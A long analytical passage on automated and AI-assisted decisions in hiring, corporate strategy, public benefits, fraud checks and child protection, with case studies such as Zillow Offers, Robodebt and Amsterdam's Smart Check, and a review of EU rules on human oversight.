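Researchers can test a CV-screening model for bias by giving it CVs that differ only in a name or another sign of race or sex. Avery and colleagues describe the findings on bias in AI screening of CVs as mixed. Passing this test doesn't show that a model ranks candidates well, since a model that ordered CVs at random would also pass.

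Other audits examine whether the ratings reflect people's qualifications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a study by Vaishampayan and colleagues (2025) that compared recruiters' ratings of real CVs with those of GPT-4, a model several generations behind those now on sale. The two sets of ratings agreed only to a limited extent, and better instructions improved the match on some qualities but not others. This disagreement means that an employer who replaces recruiters with a model will select different people. It doesn't prove that the model was wrong, because decades of research on holistic judgement suggest that recruiters' ratings are a poor standard.

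Castleman and colleagues (2026) tested models on candidates whose qualifications differed in known ways, and on others who were equally qualified, to avoid relying on recruiters' opinions. When candidates are equally qualified, a model should decline to choose. A system that always picks a winner will reject people who are just as qualified, and may do so because of something irrelevant, such as writing style. Applicants increasingly use language models to write their CVs, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that the models assessing those CVs may prefer text written by a model.

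*When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) considers a future in which applicants' AI agents deal with employers' agents. It compares a model that reads each CV once with an exchange between two agents. The exchange changed both how many CVs got through and which ones. Some effects varied in size, and even in direction, between language models. The researchers constructed the CVs from a single collection of job adverts and had no outcome data, so they couldn't tell which method was fairer or more accurate. If the effects really vary this much, an applicant's chances may depend on which model the employer uses.

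An applicant might get different results from different employers if their screening systems come from different vendors. However, Bommasani and colleagues point out that these systems can still reject the same people, especially if they share training data or an underlying model. For example, ten vendors serving ten employers could all use the same language model to screen CVs.

### Scattered bias and repeated error

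Recruiters make many mistakes, so algorithms should be compared with real recruiters rather than an ideal interviewer. In the experiment with invented applicants, employers discriminated against people with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who hired against the results of a job test tended to get workers who left sooner.

But an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes can still do more harm to the people it wrongly rejects. Suppose each of ten recruiters wrongly rejects 40% of good applicants, roughly at random. A good applicant who tries all ten has about one chance in 10,000 of being rejected by all of them. Now suppose all ten employers adopt an algorithm that wrongly rejects only 20% of good applicants, but always the same ones. Each employer would make half as many mistakes and would see its own results improve, but one good applicant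 in five would be rejected by all ten. In a US lawsuit against Workday, another maker of hiring software, a man says its tools helped to reject him for job after job.

The contrast is weaker if recruiters share a prejudice, because an applicant whom they all mark down for the same reason doesn't get ten separate chances either. But in the experiment with invented applicants, responses were close to independent. Since those applicants differed mainly in traits such as race, sex and age, this suggests that bias was too weak or too uneven to get the same people rejected everywhere. Responses may be less independent in a small town or a profession where everyone knows everyone.

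A shared algorithm's mistakes are easier to find and correct than those of many separate recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues could run hundreds of models on the same 939 people, which nobody could do with hundreds of recruiters, and a vendor can fix a faulty model for every client at once. But someone has to test the models for each position separately. Bommasani and colleagues could do so only because pymetrics gave them its data, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.

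Employers could also have a person review every automated rejection. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which such a review improved applicants' view of the organisation, though the studies didn't establish that it improved the decisions. For an average pymetrics position, someone would have to review about 1,000 rejections and would probably only glance at each one.

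Interviewing a random 2% of the people below the cut-off, or about 20 per position, would be more useful. It would give some people who keep failing the same test a chance to meet an employer. If the firm hired the most promising of them and pooled the results over many vacancies, it would start to learn how low scorers perform at work. If they did as well as high scorers who had passed the same interviews, the firm would have good reason to stop using the test.

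## Strategy and the boardroom: rare decisions and changing conditions

A board deciding whether to buy a rival has few comparable cases to learn from, whereas an employer that hires hundreds of people a year can find out fairly soon whether its screening test works. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, describe strategic decisions as high-stakes commitments that are hard to reverse and affect one another. Feedback on them is slow and noisy, and there is often no clear precedent.

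Suppose one method of choosing acquisitions succeeds 50% of the time and another 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a company would have to make about 390 acquisitions with each method, which would take 78 years at a total of ten acquisitions a year.

Rivals also react, so a forecast of profits in a new market may hold only until the companies already there cut their prices. A bank can only approve or block a payment, but a board doesn't start with a complete list of options, so someone has to think of an acquisition before anyone can estimate whether it will be profitable.

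Conditions may also change before the results arrive. This can cause distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it has to predict. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. If a coffee chain that has always opened in city centres moves into the suburbs, it will serve more families, but a model trained on enough data about families may still predict well. Sometimes the link between the features and the outcome changes. If office staff start working from home, a city-centre shop will sell less than it used to on the same kind of day, and the old records can't show how much less. Testing the model on cases held back from training won't reveal the problem, because those cases also come from the old conditions.

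### Sales forecasts that managers adjust

A company usually forecasts sales before it builds a factory or drops a product. Software makes a first forecast from past sales, and staff then adjust it, ostensibly to allow for exceptional circumstances, as Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) put it. For example, a planner may know that a supermarket will promote the product next month. The case for these adjustments is a routine form of the broken-leg argument, and companies make enough of these forecasts to test it.

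In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a food manufacturer, a drug company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. The food manufacturer's staff adjusted 91% of their forecasts. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

Each error is expressed as a percentage of actual sales. If the software forecasts 600 units, a planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580, the planner has increased the error from 3.4% to 12.1%. Excluding the retailer, planners' adjustments reduced the software's average error by 3.6 percentage points.

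Large adjustments tended to help, probably because planners made them only when they had good information. Small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, more than a third of which were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin attribute these errors to optimism, which colleagues in sales encourage. If the planners had made only their downward adjustments, they would have reduced the average error by over 20 points.

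That last figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because percentage errors are larger when forecasts are too high than when they are too low by the same amount. A company that forecasts 150 and sells 50 has an error of 200%, while one that forecasts 50 and sells 150 has an error of 67%. But downward adjustments also did better on the median error, which extreme cases affect less. A company could reasonably ask for a written reason before anyone raises a forecast. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies did so effectively.

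The retailer's upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%, but its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and they also called these estimates forecasts. The right stock level depends on costs, as the bank's threshold does. If an unsold item costs 1 and a missed sale costs 4, the retailer should stock enough that it runs out only 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, of the time. The retailer had never chosen such a figure, and other managers could easily have mistaken its stock targets for expected sales.

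Distribution shift can also be an excuse for discarding old data. Forecasters at one company never used data more than three years old because "back then the trends were different", but there was no sign that they had tested this. Some forecasters fitted their models to only six months of sales, which makes it very hard to distinguish a trend from random movement.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property-listings company, bet much more on its forecasts. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes, renovated them and resold them. To decide what to pay, it had to predict what each home would sell for months later.

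In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow Group (2021) then wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the following quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It was presumably committed to these purchases, since it had already stopped signing new contracts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) put the operation's total third-quarter loss at more than $380 million. Zillow closed the business and announced it would cut a quarter of its workforce.

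The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. Errors specific to individual homes can't easily explain a loss that large. If Zillow had misjudged each home independently, with a typical error of $30,000, the average error over 9,680 homes would have been only about $300. A mistake about the whole market doesn't average out. Although buying one more house was a routine decision, holding thousands at once was a strategic bet on house prices.

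Zillow changed its explanation. In October it attributed a pause in purchases to a renovation backlog and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer says that Zillow blamed a labour shortage but had in fact misread the market and overpaid. When Zillow closed the business, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that the business would have needed too much capital.

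These explanations are compatible, since a company with a backlog holds homes for longer and has to forecast prices further ahead. The size of the loss doesn't show how much of it came from the model and how much from managers' decision to buy so fast. Managers who had a realistic idea of the model's uncertainty could have bought fewer homes.

A firm can also lose money with an unbiased model because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose a firm values half of a group of $300,000 homes at $320,000 and the other half at $280,000, and offers $10,000 below its valuation. Owners who know what their homes are worth will accept $310,000 and refuse $270,000. The firm's errors average zero across all the homes, but it loses $10,000 on every one it buys. It is unclear how much this contributed to Zillow's losses.

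### The argument over theory

Zillow at least had records of millions of earlier house sales, whereas a company creating a new kind of product has no past sales to learn from. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI's predictions from data differ from human reasoning based on theories of cause and effect, and that AI will therefore not replace people in decisions under uncertainty.

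Felin and Holweg use the term "data–belief asymmetry" for a gap between what the data support and what someone believes. Their main example is powered flight. A long record of failed attempts would have supported a prediction that the next one would fail too. People who believed otherwise could work out which problems stood in the way and run experiments on them. Such a belief can be useful because acting on it produces new data.

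*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) is a debate among seven researchers. One of them, Felin, imagines a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633, when Galileo was on trial. He expects the model's answer would be that Galileo's theory was wrong, because that was the view in most of those texts. He also objects that models learn what works on average across many firms, whereas a strategy has to suit one firm and often depends on seeing value where others don't.

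Felipe Csaszar replies that people also learn only from the past. AI systems could search far more combinations of products and markets than a management team, with some agents proposing plans and others criticising them or playing competitors. Karim Lakhani adds that the Wright brothers drew on 30 years of earlier research and failures, so even their breakthrough partly recombined what was already known.

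The Galileo example is weaker than it looks. Most educated people in 1633 would have failed the same test, and a company choosing between a model and its managers doesn't usually have a manager comparable to Galileo. Famous cases also leave out the people who defied the evidence and were wrong. Theory-led judgement is a good basis for investment only if a company has some way of telling beforehand which people defying the evidence are right.

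Bonelli's 2025 study of venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, is better evidence for Felin's view. Investors who adopted machine-learning tools moved towards start-ups that resembled past successes. They became better at predicting ordinary outcomes but less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, very large successes. This matters because one such company can earn a fund more than all its other investments combined.

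### Can language models pick winners?

Csaszar's side of the argument also draws on experiments. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) tested whether a language model could write and rate business plans. According to Allen and McDonald's summary, evaluators preferred plans edited by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to the human versions by 0.14 standard deviations. That would put an average edited plan ahead of about 56% of the originals. The model's ratings of start-ups correlated at 0.52 with those of expert judges. But a plan that impresses investors can still fail, and ratings that match those of experts may include the same mistakes.

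In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested forecasts by people and large language models against real outcomes. They used 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the results. The models and people read the same anonymous 500-word summaries and predicted which projects would raise the most.

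About 20 models each made 870 comparisons, judging every possible pair of the 30 projects in both orders. The same comparisons were divided among 346 managers, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all the projects. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the money raised by each ranking's top five projects as a share of what the true top five raised.

| Ranking | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top-five money |
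|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| The best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| The managers together | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| The worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The best model clearly outperformed the managers, but its lead over the best investor falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Picking the best of 20 models after seeing the results also overstates its performance, though the same models were again among the strongest when Csaszar and colleagues tested 26 more projects without human competitors. The managers' low score also calls for caution, because each manager made only three comparisons and most pairs were judged by just one or two people. Averaging the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a worse result than using the model's ranking alone.

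The managers' ranking was poor overall, but its top five captured 85% of the available money. The true top five raised about 88% of the money that went to all 30 projects, and the most successful project alone raised about $482,000, or 41% of the top five's total. Any ranking that left that project out of its top five would have captured less than 60%, which probably explains why every ranking captured either at least 83% or less than half. The study is therefore good evidence that models can sort ordinary projects, but it provides little evidence about whether they can spot the rare successes that Felin has in mind.

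The projects also already existed, and the forecasters couldn't influence how they turned out. Allen and McDonald tested models on a business-school simulation about a battery company, where decisions have consequences. Over eight rounds, the player divides a research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. The score combines total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. Allen and McDonald compared the results of 34 models with past results from 249 MBA students.

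Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 scored higher than the average student, but later and more capable ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lower. They made large profits but spent too little on the new technology. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best forecaster in the Kickstarter tournament, so a model can predict other people's projects well and still do worse than students at running a company. The result depends on how much the score rewards growth. Owners who wanted immediate profits might have preferred the later models' approach.

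Developers have released stronger models since both tests, so neither test establishes a lasting limit. Csaszar and colleagues also cite research in which the combined forecasts of several language models rivalled those of elite groups of human forecasters. Such results come from competitions whose questions have clear answers that arrive fairly soon. Csaszar concludes that researchers must make strategy easier to verify before AI can learn it. Jessica Hullman, another participant in the debate, doubts that anyone knows what correct answers would look like for big decisions that depend on innovation. According to the Academy of Management's summary, the editors of the journal issue that published the debate expect AI to enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure.

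Mari Sako objects that strategy starts with deciding what problem the company has. Better forecasts wouldn't settle that, because two companies with the same data may reasonably see different problems. A model can suggest problems, but somebody still has to choose among them. This choice resembles the judgement about payoffs that any decision requires, except that the people making it may not yet know the possible outcomes.

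### Executives who ask a chatbot

Most executives who use a language model ask it for advice and then decide for themselves. In an experiment that Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders described in Harvard Business Review in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives forecast the price of Nvidia shares a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise afterwards. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their final forecasts were worse than those of the people who talked to colleagues.

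All the participants forecast the same share price, so the experiment has far fewer independent tests than participants. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply, the optimists would have done better. The increase in confidence is more worrying, because an executive who feels surer of a forecast may risk more on it. Lakhani describes a similar risk in an experiment with management consultants. Those using GPT-4 did 40% better on tasks within its abilities but 20% worse on tasks beyond them.

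James Evans suggests companies should let people see AI systems disagree. In his team's experiments, people who received a single credible recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true information from false. People did better when two AI systems argued in front of them, one on each side of their initial view.

### Choosing directors and advising boards

Choosing a company's directors is more like hiring than like entering a market, because thousands of companies do it and shareholders vote on the directors. Erel, Stern and colleagues (2021), in *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning*, trained models to predict how much support new directors of US companies would later receive from shareholders. To get round the selective-labels problem, they compared each director with people who had joined the boards of smaller companies nearby at about the same time.

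Directors whom the models predicted would do badly received less shareholder support than the available alternatives. They were more likely to be men, held more directorships and had larger networks than the candidates the models selected, and companies with weaker governance were more likely to nominate them. This suggests some boards choose familiar names over better candidates. But shareholders see little of what directors do in meetings, so their votes only roughly measure how useful a director is. A model trained on votes could also favour people who avoid controversy.

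Some companies have announced that an AI system has joined their board. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, said it had appointed VITAL, an algorithm that assessed life-science companies. VITAL had no legal standing as a director. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, gave a system called Aiden Insight a seat as a non-voting observer. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in 2025 that its system, SKAI, would vote.

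A seat or a vote is a poor guide to how much influence such a system has. On a board with eight other members, its vote settles a majority decision only when the others split four to four. A system with no vote may have far more influence if it writes the summary that every director reads before the meeting, especially if nobody checks what the summary left out.

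## Public authorities: benefits, fraud checks and child protection

A benefits office that trusts a bad forecast can demand money from people who have very little, whereas a company board that trusts one loses its shareholders' money. Claimants can't take their claim to another office, and many will struggle to contest a mistake because that takes records, time and sometimes a lawyer.

A public authority also has only the powers the law gives it. A phone company can stop sending someone discounts because of a pattern in its data. An agency that wants a benefit back has to show that the claimant was not entitled to it, and a calculation that is right on average doesn't show this for any particular claimant.

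### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated averaging rule to find benefit claimants who had under-reported their earnings. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used no machine learning, so its failure was one of automation and law.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the procedure. The system took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the system treated this as under-reporting, and the person was invited to prove otherwise. If they didn't, the agency demanded repayment.

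In an invented example, a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Her average over the year is $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid $175 in each of those 13 fortnights. She is given a debt of $2,275, although she owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

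She would have needed payslips or bank statements that might be several years old to clear herself. The department could have compelled others to produce these, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department's letters didn't explain how a debt had arisen, and for some periods gave no phone number.

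An agency that treats a missing reply as proof that someone owes money can create many false debts. Suppose it sends letters to 1,000 people, 200 of whom under-reported their income. None of the 200 can show that their reports were correct, and half of the other 800 also fail to, because they have lost their payslips or never opened the letter. The agency then issues 600 demands, and two thirds of them are wrong.

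By the end of 2016, people were publicly questioning the scheme's accuracy and legality. The department paused it in January 2017. But in April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that it complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. It ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

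Officials had received a similar warning in 2014. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people. It didn't refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

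The government had asserted debts against about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Jenkins (2021) reports in *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* that the judge found at least A$1.763 billion in debts had been unlawfully asserted. The government cancelled the debts, promised refunds and paid A$112 million in a first settlement.

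A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, then produced new evidence. In June 2026, a judge set aside the first settlement and approved another, worth an additional A$475 million (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). About 125,000 people had registered for a share (The New Daily, 2026, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), which works out at an average of A$3,800 each.

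The court's declarations covered debts based solely on averaging, where the government had no other evidence that the person's earnings were steady. A mismatch between tax records and reported income could still have been a good reason to ask an employer for payslips. Requiring an official to approve each debt would have changed little if they saw only the averaged figure.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

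In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, the tax administration used a learned risk model from 2013 to choose which claims an official should check. One of its inputs was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials were not told why a claim had scored highly. They therefore had to look for something wrong without knowing what had raised the suspicion.

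The most severe consequences came from how the administration applied the law. It made parents repay a whole year's benefit over small faults, such as not paying their full share of the childcare costs. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until 2019. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The administration also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency of fraud.

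Parents, lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed this over several years. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, "Unprecedented Injustice", in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The Dutch data-protection authority found the administration's use of nationality discriminatory and fined the administration.

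It is unclear how many of these families came under suspicion because of the model rather than a tip-off or an official's hunch. A better model might have led to checks on fewer innocent parents, but a parent who had made a small mistake would still have faced the same ruinous demand.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating such mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is a first-hand investigation of the result, based on the city's code and on tests the city ran for the journalists. Smart Check scored new welfare applications using 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnicity. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, call the applicant in or visit their home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more incorrect applications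 among them.

It had to decide what fairness meant. The table shows Lighthouse's figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model. A wrong flag is a flag on an application that didn't warrant investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
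| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The measures disagree partly because a larger share of non-Dutch applications counted as warranting investigation. The figures imply about 60%, compared with 47% for Dutch applicants. These percentages may be biased, since the training labels came from past investigations and, as the city admitted, were open to subjective interpretation.

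Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

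The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the rest. This almost eliminated the difference in wrong flags between the two groups. But the model became less fair to full-time parents, whom the city had not tried to protect, and the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially.

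A more accurate model could narrow several of the gaps at once, so Lighthouse goes too far in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. An imperfect model will still leave some disparity, as COMPAS did.

In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the reweighted model screened all incoming applications. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. Some of this may have been chance, since the pilot lasted only three months. The model also led to more investigations, but the chance of finding something wrong was nearly the same as with caseworkers. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

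The extra investigations probably arose because more than half of the training examples were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. If a model is trained on data in which half the cases are positive, and then scores applicants of whom only 7% are, a score of 0.56 corresponds to an actual probability of about 9%. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, as Lighthouse points out, but the choice of threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

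The city had consulted welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Their objections suggest that equal error rates would not have satisfied everyone. The city still deserves credit for testing the model, opening it to scrutiny and stopping the project. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

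### A risk score in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested a score that did seem to help. Their experiment took place in a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to discuss reports of possible child abuse or neglect. The teams have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to a family, and they send one in about 30% of cases.

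The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% risk, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model drew mainly on the household's history with child protection and didn't use the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything the model used, so the tool mostly saved them from piecing together a long record.

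For 17 months, the trial randomised whether a household's score was available to the team. It covered 4,681 children. Workers didn't have to consult or follow the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm from hospital records, which the child-protection agency had no part in producing. Injury-related admissions fell by 21%, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of more than 40% to a slight rise (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not the way to combine them, and another method gave p = 0.100. But all six outcomes moved in the right direction, so the tool probably reduced harm, though by an uncertain amount.

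The teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring children more often. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits than the equivalent children in the control group. Among children they did investigate, the share with an injury on record rose from 6% to about 11%. With the score available, the teams wrote more often in their notes about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. This suggests that having the history summarised left them more time to consider what had changed.

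A high score alone is also a poor reason to investigate. It predicts risk, not how much an investigation would help, and investigators had visited 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. The law also requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. If a new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect, a long history doesn't justify an investigation.

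Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score would outperform the algorithm alone, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the score helped. They could not legally let the algorithm decide, so they estimated what would have happened if it had chosen the riskiest 30% for investigation. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that no child would have been worse off when it cancelled an investigation that workers had ordered. On realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, workers with the score did slightly better than this best case for the algorithm, but the difference could easily be chance. Automation would probably have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated on their own, and workers with the score avoided this increase.

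The score also seemed to correct a racial bias in the workers' decisions. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and this gap largely disappeared when teams had the tool. But the sample included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the finding needs repeating elsewhere.

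These results are more encouraging than those of the pretrial trial, where the score changed little, or of Wisconsin's dropout warnings, which may have had no effect. In Colorado, group discussion and the workers' access to the new allegation, which the model lacked, may both have helped. The trial didn't vary either factor, so we can't tell from it how much they mattered.

### Flags, proof and outcomes

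A score can do harm even if it only starts an inquiry. The Dutch risk model only chose files for checking, but a check could end in ruin for a family that had made a small mistake. A home visit from a fraud investigator or a child-protection worker can also be traumatic, even if it finds nothing. An authority therefore has to count the harm of needless inquiries when it sets its threshold, and limit what can follow from an inquiry.

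Who has to find the evidence matters at least as much. In Colorado, investigators had to establish whether a child had come to harm. A family's silence didn't confirm the allegation, whereas under Robodebt claimants who didn't respond were given a debt. An agency can often get payslips from an employer more easily than a former employee can. Requiring the agency to get them before it demands money would also reveal how often its suspicions are wrong.

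An authority that measures success by the money it recovers can mistake its errors for success. In the example of 1,000 letters, any of the 400 wrong demands that people paid would have counted as money recovered. Amsterdam's measure was better but still depended on investigators' opinions of what deserved investigation. The city also let the model replace caseworkers entirely during the pilot, so it could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Random assignment, as in Colorado, would have kept that comparison possible.

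The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, including a clear route to review, and a body to audit them. It also wanted agencies to publish their rules for independent experts to check. In October 2025, the country's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

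One of the 23 declared that it didn't use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. The declaration can still be true, because a fee calculator isn't AI. Robodebt wasn't AI either. It needed only division and subtraction, so rules that apply only to AI might not cover a similar scheme. The commissioner wants agencies to disclose every kind of automated decision-making they use, including simple calculators.

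## What the law requires of human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main rule on automated decisions, would apply to a scheme like Robodebt because it applies whether or not a system uses AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused loan or benefit usually meets that test, unlike a badly chosen advertisement.

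There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. The GDPR therefore doesn't require someone to look at every case before a decision takes effect.

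Article 22 stops applying if a person takes a real part in the decision, so an organisation has a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. The EU's data-protection authorities have tried to prevent this with joint guidelines, under which a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies an automatically generated profile without actually influencing the result.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the contract exception so that a firm could use it even where a person could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree before such a proposal becomes law.

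### When a score is already the decision

The company that calculates a score is often not the one that acts on it. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled (case C-634/21) that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have had little protection, because the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

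The Court didn't say how strong the influence has to be. If a lender's staff review 1,000 low-scoring applicants and approve three, they are adding very little, and the score has probably determined the outcome. If they approve 150 after looking at payslips, the score is only part of the evidence. Many lenders will fall in between. The same reasoning could plausibly apply to a hiring-software company whose clients reject nearly everyone it doesn't recommend.

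A second ruling (C-203/22), in February 2025, dealt with explanations. An Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of how the check had used their data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be. For example, a customer could be told that they scored 44, needed 50, and would have scored 52 after two years at the same address instead of six months. A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

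### Duties to oversee a system

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, whereas the GDPR gives people rights when no human takes a real part in a decision. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, assess eligibility for public benefits or score people's creditworthiness. The entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection, so it wouldn't cover the bank's model for card payments.

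Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign suitable people to oversee them. In general, nobody has to approve each result, so one person could oversee a system that ranks thousands of applicants. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) notes that the legal meaning of effective oversight is complex and not yet clear.

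Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Until December 2027, the GDPR remains the main EU protection for applicants whom a hiring system rejects.

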